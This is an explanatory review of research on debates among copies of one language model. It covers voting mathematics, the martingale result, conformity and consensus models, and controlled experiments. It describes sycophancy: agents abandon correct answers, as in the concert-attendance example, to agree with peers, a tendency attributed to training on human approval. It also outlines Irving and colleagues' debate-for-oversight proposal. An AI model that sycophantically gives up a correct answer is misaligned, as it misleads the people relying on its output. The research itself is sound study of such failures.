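# Conformity and Convergence in Debates Among Copies of One Language Model

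## How a debate among copies of one model works

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again, usually over two or three rounds, and then a vote decides the final answer. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest and most studied form of debate, all the participants run the same model. Each running copy is an agent, and the agents working on one question form a panel. A panel of copies is called a same-model panel, or a "homogeneous" panel in research papers.

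*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows such a debate on a multiple-choice puzzle. A cube has a positive integer on each of its six faces. Each corner is labeled with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there, and the eight products add up to 1,001. The choices for the sum of the six integers are 18 (A), 13 (B), 1,001 (C) and 31 (D). In round 0, three copies of the model behind ChatGPT worked alone and answered A, C and D. Each copy then read the other two solutions and answered again, and all three chose D. D is correct because the eight products add up to the product of the three sums of opposite faces. Since 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, those sums are 7, 11 and 13, which total 31. In a second round of revision, each copy would read two solutions that agree with its own, and a vote over the final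 answers gives D.

A vote at round 0 would have been a three-way tie. The tie rule in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) picks the tied answer whose letter comes first in the alphabet, so the panel would have answered A and been wrong. The exchange therefore seems to have helped, but the answers alone don't show why two copies changed theirs. They may have checked the third copy's argument and found it sound, deferred to it without checking, or found their own mistakes simply by looking again. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) points out that three agreeing agents can be three pieces of evidence or one decision copied twice.

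The distinction matters in practice because developers now run models in teams and often treat agreement within the team as a check on errors. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, May 2026) described heavy spending on such systems and measured how many tokens the exchange uses. On hard mathematics and science questions, panels of ten copies of small open models used up to 28,631 tokens per problem. The panels used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the same copies did when they revised alone.

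### Why identical copies disagree

Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model computes. Given the same text, they compute essentially the same probabilities for the next token. Their replies can still differ because the program picks each token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, sampling is why ChatGPT gives different replies when asked the same question several times.

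A setting called temperature controls how often the program chooses a token other than the most likely one. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 raises the more likely token's probability to about 73 per cent, and at 0 the program always chooses it. One different token early on can change much of the rest of the solution, because the model conditions everything it writes next on that token. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran their panels at 0.4 because, they argue, copies at 0 would produce near-identical solutions and have nothing to debate.

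Copies of a model can give different answers even at temperature 0, because commercial model services do not always return the same output for the same input. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five copies of GPT-4o at temperature 0 on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam set. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, about a fifth.

Prompts are another source of difference. Du and colleagues usually gave every agent the same prompt, but in one test they told the copies to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician. Accuracy on MMLU, an older exam set, rose from 71.1 to 74.2 per cent, a gain smaller than the 4.6-point margin of error they report for the first figure. Once the exchange begins, the copies no longer read the same text, because each is shown its own earlier answer as its own and the others' answers as those of peers.

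The copies share everything the model learned in training, including its mistakes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, model this by giving every agent the same initial beliefs about the possible answers and having each draw its reply at random from those beliefs. If the beliefs favour a wrong answer, most of the copies will probably give it. In this respect, a panel of copies is more like one doctor consulted three times than three doctors. Du and colleagues saw this effect in early work. When many copies gave the same answer to a factual question, they found it very hard to persuade any copy to change its answer. They suggested that how easily a copy is persuaded might indicate how sure the model is.

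### The protocol of Du and colleagues

Most later studies use the 2023 procedure or a close relative of it. On a multiple-choice question it runs as follows.

1. Each agent receives the question, with a request to explain its answer and to put the chosen letter in brackets at the end. No agent sees another's reply.
2. The program that runs the debate pastes the other agents' full replies into a new message to each agent, under a line that presents them as solutions "from other agents".
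3. The same message tells the agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", to examine its own solution along with theirs, and to give an updated answer in the same form.
4. The program repeats the exchange with the newest replies. All agents revise at once, so each responds to what its peers wrote in the round before.
5. After the last round the panel's answer is the one that most agents give.

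Later studies explicitly describe the vote in the last step. Du and colleagues found that their agents almost always reached a single answer, so there was little need for a vote. They call the first answers "Round 1", while most later papers count rounds from 0.

The procedure adds no outside information, as the agents have no search tool or answer key. No agent has a side to defend, although other designs require agents to oppose one another.

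Du and colleagues tested the method with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a model from March 2023, mostly using three agents and two rounds, and only a hundred questions on most tasks. Their observations are now dated, but they shaped much of the later work. They described the agents as relatively "agreeable" and guessed that this came from training models to follow instructions and please human raters. Changing a few words in the prompt changed how agreeable the agents were. When one prompt asked for an updated response "based off the opinion of other agents", the agents agreed quickly. When another presented the same opinions only as additional advice, the agents were more stubborn, the debates ran longer and the final answers were better. On arithmetic, accuracy also improved with more rounds, but levelled off after about four.

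Du and colleagues reported some debates in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the panel ended with the right one. A vote on the first answers could not have done that, and these debates remain the best early evidence that the exchange can do more than a vote. In other debates, an agent gave up a right answer for a wrong one. One problem states that a report of 48 people at a concert overstates the attendance by 20 per cent. One copy divided 48 by 1.2 and got the right answer, 40. The other took 20 per cent off 48 and got 38.4. After two rounds of revision, both answered 38. Du and colleagues noted that in such cases the agents would confidently affirm the shared wrong answer.

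### Debate to improve an answer and debate to inform a judge

An older proposal, also called debate, has a different aim. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Two agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

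In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration in advance but can follow this one line of argument. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test in each setting. The debate is mainly a way to train the agents, and after training a user could take the opening answer and skip the debate.

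Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes debate for oversight from debate for answer generation. In Irving and colleagues' oversight game, an agent that abandons its line of argument concedes defeat, so if Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, Bob should win. In Du and colleagues' 2023 answer-generation protocol, agents have nobody to persuade and no penalty for switching, and the procedure succeeds when agents with wrong answers give them up. Evidence that panels of copies agree too readily therefore counts directly against the 2023 protocol. It bears only indirectly on the oversight proposal, because training there rewards each agent for holding out against the other.

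### Three baselines

A claim that debate improved an answer needs a baseline, and three are common. The first, which uses the least compute, is one agent that answers once. The second is a vote without debate, which takes the most common answer at round 0. The third is reconsideration without peers, also called the no-peer control, in which each agent answers again without seeing the others' replies. The table gives accuracy in per cent from two studies that ran all three.

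| Condition | Du and colleagues: GPT-3.5, arithmetic | Du and colleagues: GPT-3.5, school mathematics | Hao and colleagues: GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0 | 77.0 | 75.13 |
| Vote without debate | 69.0 | 81.0 | 76.22 |
| Reconsideration without peers | 72.1 (one agent) | 75.0 (one agent) | 77.35 (five agents, then a vote) |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 | 77.35 |

Each row in the table of results from Hao and colleagues adds one step to the procedure in the row above. Using five answers instead of one raises accuracy by about 1.1 points, and having the agents reconsider their answers raises it by another 1.1. Letting the agents read each other's answers and reasoning while they reconsider does not make the vote more accurate, but it uses 57 per cent more tokens. These figures come from a single round of exchange, which Hao and colleagues ran only on questions where the five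 copies had disagreed.

The results of Du and colleagues appear far more favourable to debate, especially in arithmetic. But their reconsideration baseline is a single agent that criticises its own work, so the gap between it and debate combines the effect of peers with the effect of having three agents. On school mathematics, debate scores 4 points higher than the plain vote, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points on each score. They omitted the vote on MMLU, saying that individual responses were hard to compare, although MMLU answers are letters and easy to count. Choi and colleagues later compared debate with the vote on seven benchmarks and found that the vote explains most of debate's gains.

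The baseline most often missing from early work has agents reconsider their answers without seeing their peers' replies. As Qian notes, a model may change its answer simply because it is asked again. Researchers who only compare answers before and after a debate attribute such changes to the peers. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) found that when a panel of seven different models judged whether computer code was correct, a second look alone produced most of the rise in agreement. The control has to match the debate closely, including in its wording. Batra and colleagues give each agent the same message as in the debate, with only the peers' replies removed, for the same number of rounds. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Hao and colleagues found that agents changed 8.8 per cent of their answers when the prompt merely asked them to answer again, and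 16.7 per cent when it asked them to reconsider. If only the debate prompt urged reflection, the peers would look more influential than they are.

### Convergence, conformity, sycophancy, collapse and correction

Convergence is a rise in agreement among the agents over the rounds, whatever its cause and whether or not the answer is right. The copies converged on the right answer in the cube puzzle and on a wrong one in the concert problem.

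Conformity is narrower. It means changing to a peer's answer when the change would not have happened without seeing the peer. For example, an agent might answer B, keep B when asked again on its own, and switch to C after learning that two peers chose C. Hao and colleagues count this pattern, which they call strict conformity. The test is imperfect because sampling varies between runs, so an agent that kept B in one solitary run might have dropped it in the next. The pattern is therefore better evidence of how often agents conform over many questions than of whether they conformed in any single case.

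Sycophancy is agreement with another party at the expense of accuracy. The term first described models that echo a user's opinions. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute sycophancy to training on human approval, which Du and colleagues had earlier guessed was the cause of models' agreeableness. Conformity isn't sycophantic when it leads to a correct answer. In the cube puzzle, the copies that first answered A and C may have switched to the correct answer, D, only because they saw it, which would be conformity without sycophancy. The copy that had correctly worked out 40 concertgoers showed both if it gave way only because its peer said 38.4.

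A collapse is a change in the panel's vote from a correct majority at round 0 to a wrong majority at the end, and a correction is the reverse. If three agents start with D, D and A and all finish with A, the panel has collapsed if D was right and corrected itself if A was right. Collapses and corrections can cancel out almost completely. Li and colleagues ran three copies of the model GLM-4.6, with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off, on 200 MMLU-Pro questions. The accuracy of the panel's vote went from 76.0 per cent at round 0 to 75.5 per cent after three rounds of debate. The panel lost 6 of its 152 correct majorities and corrected 5 of its 48 wrong ones.

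Counts like these depend on how ties are treated. In the cube puzzle, the first answers, A, C and D, are tied. Under the alphabetical rule, A wins the round 0 vote, so the debate counts as a correction. In a follow-up on reasoning models, Li and colleagues code ties as undecided, and under that rule the same debate is neither a correction nor a collapse.

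## Shared starting errors and the mathematics of exchanging answers

Three copies that vote usually do better than one, even if they never read each other's answers, because two correct copies can outvote one that makes a mistake. How much the vote helps depends on how often the copies make mistakes on the same questions.

### What a vote gains from more copies

Suppose first that each question has two possible answers and that each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. Three voters produce a correct majority if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The total probability is 3p² − 2p³. If each voter is right 76 per cent of the time, the majority is right 85.5 per cent of the time, and with enough such voters it is almost never wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785. If p is below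 one half, larger groups do worse.

In another example, training has left a model leaning towards the wrong answer on 20 per cent of questions. Each copy is right with probability 0.2 on those questions and 0.9 on the rest. One copy's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76 per cent, the same as that of one independent voter. The two groups' accuracies (in per cent) diverge as the groups grow.

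| Voters | Independent voters | Copies: easier 80% of questions | Copies: misleading 20% | Copies: all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0 | 90.0 | 20.0 | 76.0 |
| 3 | 85.5 | 97.2 | 10.4 | 79.8 |
| 5 | 90.7 | 99.1 | 5.8 | 80.5 |
| Very many | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80.0 |

Three copies gain less than 4 points, compared with 9.5 for three independent voters. The score peaks at 80.5 per cent with five copies, then falls back towards 80 as more are added. With extra copies, the vote becomes nearly certain to be right on four fifths of the questions and nearly certain to be wrong on the rest.

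*Odds Law* (2026) proves in general that, as a committee grows, its chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of situations in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right, which is 20 per cent here. Shared difficulties that never push members' chance of being right below one half only slow the approach to a correct majority. Correlation also limits a committee's effective number of independent voters. If γ is the correlation between two members' results, the share of correct votes in even a huge committee varies as much as it would among 1/γ independent voters. In the example γ is about 0.43, so by this measure no number of copies is equivalent to more than about 2.3 independent voters.

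*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies stock-market calls by three language models, lets difficulty vary smoothly instead of dividing questions into two classes. If each voter has the same better-than-chance accuracy p, the accuracy of a vote of three then falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p as the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 1. The study used three different models, but different models can also share so many errors that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates a panel of nine is worth about two independent votes.

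### When the most common answer is the right one

With more than two options, the right answer can win without a majority. Choi and colleagues prove a voting theorem for this case. Let K be the number of possible answers and N the number of copies, and let Δ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most popular wrong one. If Δ is positive and N is larger than K/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

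1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²),

which approaches 1 as N grows. A copy that gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time will do, provided that it gives no other answer as often.

A majority vote over many samples reliably picks the right answer only if that answer is the model's single most likely one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. The probability that the right answer beats a given rival therefore tends to 1 if the right answer is more likely than the rival, to one half if they are equally likely, and to 0 if it is less likely. A large vote therefore identifies the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

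The theorem is only a rough guide for panels of the usual size, because its bound may not cover them. For example, if the four options have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, Δ is 0.1 and the bound applies only above 400 copies. Choi and colleagues give another bound for panels of any size whose members are right more than half the time. For three copies that are each right with probability 2/3, it guarantees only that the vote is correct at least 15 per cent of the time, while the true figure is 74 per cent.

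The same condition explains why variety can make voting less accurate. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) contrasts voting with picking the best of many attempts. More varied attempts help when picking the best, because only one attempt has to be good, but they can make a vote worse if the right answer is no longer the most common one.

### Debate as counting answers

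Choi and colleagues next model what happens when the copies read one another's answers and revise. An agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. Suppose there are two answers and the belief is (2, 1), with the right answer first. To reply, the agent draws a pair of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities that add up to 1, and then uses that pair to draw its answer. Averaged over both draws, the chance of the right answer is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. A belief of (20, 10) gives the same chance but changes less in response to other agents' answers.

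After each round, every agent adds 1 to the entry for each answer it has seen, including its own. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the same update when the answers are independent draws from the distribution the agent is estimating. The arguments behind the answers do not affect the update.

Take three agents that all start at (2, 1) and all see one another's answers. Four things can happen in the first round.

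| Right answers at round 0 | Probability | New belief of every agent | Chance that each agent is right next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | (5, 1) | 5/6 |
| 2 | 12/27 | (4, 2) | 4/6 |
| 1 | 6/27 | (3, 3) | 3/6 |
| 0 | 1/27 | (2, 4) | 2/6 |

The average new chance is (8 × 5 + 12 × 4 + 6 × 3 + 1 × 2)/(27 × 6), which is 108/162, or 2/3 again. The exchange changes the belief in all but one case, yet leaves its average the same. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example.

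A vote at round 0 would be right in the top two rows of the table, which together have probability 20/27, or 74.1 per cent. If the copies exchange answers once, reply again and then vote, the vote is right 72.4 per cent of the time. Each copy is as accurate as before, but all three now answer from a shared belief that the exchange has moved up or down. Within the model, their errors, which were independent at round 0, are therefore more likely to coincide, and the vote corrects fewer of them.

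The steady average also doesn't show what happens in individual debates. If all three agents start with the wrong answer, each then has a one-in-three chance of being right, and a fresh vote is right only 26 per cent of the time. The expected value of their belief stays at 1/3 from then on, so it has no tendency to recover. Each round can also move the belief less than the one before, because it adds three counts to a larger total (3 in the first round, 6 in the second and 9 in the third). The effect of an unlucky start can therefore last for the rest of the debate. Across many debates, panels with unlucky starts and panels with lucky ones balance out in the average.

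To prove this in general, let A be the total of an agent's numbers, p the share that belongs to the right answer, and n the number of answers it reads. If the agents it reads also have an average belief of p, then on average np of those answers are right. The expected new share is therefore (pA + np)/(A + n) = p.

This holds only when the average belief of the agents a copy reads equals its own, as it does when identical copies all read one another. It can fail when some copies don't read all the others. Choi and colleagues place three copies in a line, each starting at (1, 1), so each end copy reads only itself and the middle one. If only the copy at one end is right at round 0, the beliefs become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle copy's belief is 0.40 and the three beliefs it reads average 0.38, so its belief should drift down slightly. Such drifts don't favour the truth, however. When identical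 copies start from the same belief, the average over many complete debates stays at its starting value in a line or a ring too, because every copy still averages beliefs with the same expected value.

### Five copies on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting, using five copies each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, two small open models from 2024. The seven test sets, with 100 to 300 questions each, covered arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two replies. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven sets, in per cent, when every copy read all the others' answers.

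| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Voting was the most accurate method for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. Voting's lead for Qwen comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 per cent and the two-round debate 76. Over the other six test sets, debate averaged 73.4 per cent and the vote 73.2, far too small a difference to separate them on samples of this size. For Llama, voting still leads by 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded. These results suggest that debate did not reliably improve on the vote and seriously reduced accuracy on arithmetic.

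Choi and colleagues also checked the martingale directly by plotting the average accuracy of individual copies from round to round, and found nearly flat lines. But the lines start after the first exchange. A single Qwen copy working alone got 81.4 per cent of the arithmetic questions right, and after one exchange the average copy got 54.0. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 87.1 to 77.4, while on the medical, common-sense and sentence-completion questions it rose slightly. A model in which expected accuracy never changes cannot account for the 27-point fall in arithmetic. It fits the later rounds better, although Qwen's accuracy on formal logic still fell from 49.4 per cent after the first round to 40.5 after the fifth.

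The researchers also ran a stricter check, which gave better agreement. In debates on formal logic where each copy read only some of the others' answers, they reran the next round five times from the same state and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy just before that round. Across three rounds and both models, the two differed by at most 2.3 points.

Voting and debate scored nearly the same in their tests with stronger models. Five copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3 per cent on GSM8K by voting and 94.0 after two rounds of debate. With three copies of GPT-4, voting scored slightly higher than debate on arithmetic (99.7 against 98.7 per cent) and slightly lower on common-sense questions (87.2 against 87.8).

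Some of the disagreement with earlier studies comes from how a program finds the final answer in a reply. When Choi and colleagues used the extraction method of Du and colleagues on GSM8K, debate scored 75.3 per cent and the vote scored 67.0. When they told every copy to put its answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0 per cent and debate scored 88.7. The older method marked correct answers as wrong more often at round 0 than after debate, which made debate look useful.

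If neutral updating holds debate back, tilting the updates towards the truth should help. Choi and colleagues tested this with an answer key, fixing each copy's answer as soon as it was correct. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71 to 83 per cent. Real systems have no answer key, so they also tried using the majority answer instead. In one version, copies that agreed with the previous round's majority kept their answers, and in another, each copy adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30 per cent. Both raised the two-round average to about 76 per cent, just short of the plain vote, as one would expect from rules that favour the majority answer.

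### Copies that share a misconception

The counting model gives every answer the same small weight. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, start from a different picture, in which agreement builds much faster. They suppose that a model answers by first inferring a "concept", an underlying idea of what the question is about, and then writing a reply that fits it. In the concert problem, one concept takes the 20 per cent overstatement as a share of the true attendance (40), and another takes it as a share of the reported 48 (38.4). An agent that has read n replies gives each concept a weight proportional to

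P(concept) × P(question | concept) × P(reply 1 | concept) × … × P(reply n | concept).

Here each reply multiplies the odds of a concept. If a reply of 38.4 is twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one, one such reply doubles the odds of the wrong concept, five raise them 32-fold, and ten raise them about a thousandfold. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar replies grows, the idea common to those replies comes to determine the next reply completely, overriding the other replies and even the question. They also prove that with enough copies of one model, the concept that the panel rates most likely almost never changes from one round to the next, so the debate just confirms what the first round favoured.

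The effect on accuracy depends on the first round. Estornell and Liu define a misconception as a wrong concept that, according to the model, explains more than half of a given kind of question better than the right concept does. The more agents share the misconception, the lower the panel's expected accuracy at the end of the debate. Estornell and Liu doubt that adding models would help, because models trained on similar data tend to have the same misconceptions.

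These proofs concern very large panels and give little information about panels of three copies. They also assume that a model multiplies the replies together, treating each as independent evidence. This is a mistake because copies that share a misconception would all have made the same error. To test whether real models make this mistake, Estornell and Liu showed models eleven replies and varied how many gave one randomly chosen answer. The models became more likely to repeat that answer as more of the replies contained it.

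Three proposed methods change the replies that agents read between rounds. Diversity pruning keeps only the replies that differ most from one another, so ten versions of one argument don't count ten times. Quality pruning keeps the replies closest in meaning to the question. In misconception refutation, a model lists the errors in a reply, argues against them and writes a corrected version. Nobody can observe a model's concepts, so the two pruning methods compare sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

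Estornell and Liu tested all three together on panels of six agents over ten rounds. GPT-3.5's accuracy on high-school MMLU questions was 73 per cent for one copy, 74 after ordinary debate among six copies and 79 with the changes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it was 61, 63 and 69 per cent, with margins of about 3 points. Panels of the small model Mistral 7B gained little on either set. The study compares debate with a single copy but not with a vote at round 0, so the rise from 53 to 88 per cent on arithmetic after ordinary debate may come mostly from having six answers. Some of the changes made debate worse when used alone. Refutation also adds a round of checking, which might help even a copy with no peers.

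### When a small bias becomes a consensus

In the counting model, a panel's belief drifts without a preferred direction and every answer keeps some probability, but copies in real debates usually end up unanimous. To explain how they reach agreement, Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a model from the physics of magnets in which many small parts line up with their neighbours.

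Suppose that the agents choose between two options, and let m be the share choosing one option minus the share choosing the other. An even split gives m = 0 and unanimity gives 1 or −1. From one round to the next, leaving out random variation,

new m = tanh((λzm + h)/T).

Here λ is conformity, or how strongly each peer pulls a copy towards it, and z is the number of peers the copy reads. The model's own lean towards one option is h, and T is the sampling temperature. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that is almost straight near zero and levels off at −1 and 1.

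The result depends on whether λz/T is above or below 1. With zero lean and a 60–40 split, m starts at 0.2. If λz/T is 0.5, m shrinks to 0.10, then to 0.05, and the panel returns to an even split. If λz/T is 2, m grows to 0.38, 0.64, 0.86 and 0.94, so after four rounds 97 per cent of the agents agree. Above the threshold, even a slight lean determines which way the panel goes. The change at the threshold is abrupt in an infinitely large group, but chance smooths it in panels of three to ten agents, so their risk of a biased consensus rises gradually as λz/T passes 1.

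Okawa tested the model on tasks with no right answer, such as choosing between the letters O and I, or deciding whether Jane or John should get a set of duties. The copies were shown only one another's choices and replied with a single choice. A slight preference in the individual copies became near-unanimity within a few rounds at low temperatures, but mostly did not at high temperatures. The same pattern appeared in two tasks that were more realistic. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano that built share portfolios at low temperature quickly converged on portfolios heavily concentrated in American companies. Six copies of GPT-3.5 that compared replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 converged on favouring the GPT-3.5 replies.

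Varying the temperature is a poor test of this, because temperature also affects copies that never communicate. When λ is zero, the equation reduces to tanh(h/T), which is close to 1 when T is small compared with h, so copies with the same slight preference for O would nearly all pick it. On the task with Jane and John, Okawa's estimates of conformity were clearly positive for DeepSeek and the Llama models but negative for the GPT models, yet copies of GPT-4.1 Nano still agreed almost completely at low temperature. The growth in bias after the first round is better evidence that exchanging answers has an effect, because the temperature stays the same throughout a debate. A control without peers at each temperature would show how much of that growth the peers cause.

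According to the model, a panel is less likely to tip if the temperature is higher, each copy sees fewer peers, or the copies conform less. By the same formula, adding copies that all read one another makes tipping more likely. The model also includes a term for a pull towards the correct answer, but the controlled tests used questions with no correct answer, which set that term to zero. The tests therefore show how a preference spreads, but not whether a good argument could stop it.

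### What happens when agents can judge an argument

A copy in a real debate reads its peers' reasoning and can check it. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds this to the counting model as a "private critique", extra counts that come from an agent's own assessment of what it has read. In the example with three agents at (2, 1), suppose each agent's critique adds one count, which goes to the right answer with probability q. The expected new belief in the right answer is (4 + q)/7. If q is 0.9, the belief rises from 0.667 to 0.70. If q is 0.5, it falls to 0.64, and if q is exactly 2/3, it stays the same. Checking therefore helps only if q is higher than the agent's current belief in the right answer. On a question that misleads every copy, a biased check could still meet this condition, because that belief is low.

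In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition and test whether models meet it. They took replies that argued for right and wrong answers, deleted every stated answer and reference to an option, and matched the replies for length. Copies that read the correct reasoning favoured the right answer more than copies that read the wrong reasoning. This held for both models tested, Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B, on both GPQA and a corrected version of MMLU. The smallest average difference was about 2 in log-odds, roughly a sevenfold change in the odds. A copy that only counted answers would have shown no difference, since the replies no longer stated any.

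Whether this makes debate better than voting depends on the model. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the older Qwen2.5-3B showed no upward drift over the rounds, which is consistent with a martingale, while Qwen3-4B did better with debate than with voting. Across eight test sets, four copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8 per cent after three rounds of debate, compared with 71.6 per cent for a vote of twenty samples. Most of that 3.2-point lead comes from one set of 60 questions on moral disputes, where debate scored 50 per cent and the vote scored 30. On the other seven sets, debate led by an average of 0.8 points.

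Giving some peers' replies more weight than others can also break the martingale, but only if the weights favour correct replies. A copy that always counts the first reply twice gains nothing, since the first reply is no more likely to be right than the others. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that weighting replies by confidence produces a drift toward the correct answer if confident answers are more often correct. They also suggest drawing more first answers than the panel needs and keeping a varied selection, so that the right one is more likely to be among them. Their proof that this helps assumes that a panel with more distinct answers is at least as likely to succeed. That may hold for agents that can recognise a good argument, but if agents only count answers, adding variety may remove the right answer's lead.

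The same difference explains why two theorems seem to conflict. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote. That proof requires at least one first answer that strongly fits the true concept, along with some technical conditions. Both proofs are sound, but they differ on whether one good reply can carry special weight because of its content, which Hu and colleagues assume and Choi and colleagues rule out.

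A martingale can result from good reasoning. People who weigh evidence well cannot predict which way their own beliefs will move, because they would already have taken any predictable change into account. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests language models for this property by measuring how well a model's starting belief predicts the later change, and treats strong beliefs that grow stronger as a sign of entrenchment. But an observer who knows the right answer should see a good reasoner's belief in it rise, on average, as evidence comes in. In the counting model it does not rise, because the copies are counting draws from a belief they already share and so learn nothing new about the question from their peers' answers.

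Real copies can also depart from the martingale in the wrong direction, as Qwen did on arithmetic. In *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), models debated moves in Fibonacci Nim, a game where players take objects from a pile and the best move can be calculated. Moves that a model chose more than half the time before the debate stayed dominant afterward, and the debate reinforced the model's bias.

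Zhao and colleagues offer a way to add up these effects. The gain from debate over a vote at round 0 has three parts:

- the share of questions where a right answer is present but loses the vote, times the rate at which debate recovers it
- plus the share where no copy is right at first, times the rate at which debate finds the right answer anyway
- minus the share where the vote is already right, times the rate at which debate spoils it.

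For three of the copies in the opening example, at least one copy has the right answer but it loses the vote on 9.8 per cent of questions, no copy has it on 10.3 per cent, and the vote is right on 79.8 per cent. Suppose the copies judge arguments well enough to recover a third of the right answers that lose the vote, but never find a right answer that none of them had. Debate then gains 3.3 percentage points over voting. That gain disappears if the copies also abandon about 4 per cent of the answers that the vote had right.

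## How fast the copies agree, and how much of it peers cause

Panels of copies usually agree within a few rounds. Batra and colleagues ran panels of three copies for twelve rounds on 600 questions about facts, values and safety, using the small open models Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Of the panels that disagreed at round 0, 94 to 99 per cent were unanimous by round 12, compared with about 36 per cent in the no-peer control. Peers therefore caused most of the agreement in this test, but more than a third of it would have formed without them.

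Chance alone can produce some of that agreement. Suppose three copies choose between two answers, and each picks the right one 76 per cent of the time. If the panels that disagreed answer again, with no copy seeing another's answer, all three copies will agree 45 per cent of the time (0.76³ + 0.24³). A study that starts from disagreements and reports only the rise in agreement wrongly attributes this effect to peers.

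Agreement and accuracy can also rise together. *When Order Matters* (2026) describes a pilot test in which three agents spoke in turn on 50 GPQA-Diamond questions. Unanimity rose sharply at first and levelled off by round 4, and most of the gain in accuracy came in the same rounds. The test lacked a no-peer control, so we can't tell how much the peers contributed to either rise.

Three other studies from 2026 have such controls. Two tested panels of copies, and the third tested a panel of seven different models.

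### Ten copies, with and without their peers' solutions

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran panels of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B on two test sets. GSM-Hard consists of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers in place of the original ones. MMLU-Hard is their selection of multiple-choice questions from five difficult subjects, including college physics and formal logic. After answering alone, the copies revised twice under one of three conditions:

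- In debate, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. The prompt warned that the others "may be wrong".
- In the no-peer control, each copy got a similar request to revise but saw only its own previous answer.
- In the unrelated-text control, each copy read solutions that peers had written for different problems. This tests whether extra text changes answers whatever it is about.

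The table shows the results after the second revision, in per cent. Agreement is the average share of the ten copies that gave the panel's most common answer, and accuracy is how often the panel's vote was correct.

| Model and test set | Agreement: debate | Agreement: unrelated text | Agreement: no peers | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: unrelated text | Accuracy: no peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
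| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 83.5 | 71.4 | 73.0 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 67.6 | 40.1 | 46.5 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 42.3 | 48.7 | 55.2 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 90.1 | 80.5 | 81.7 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 79.6 | 62.1 | 64.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |
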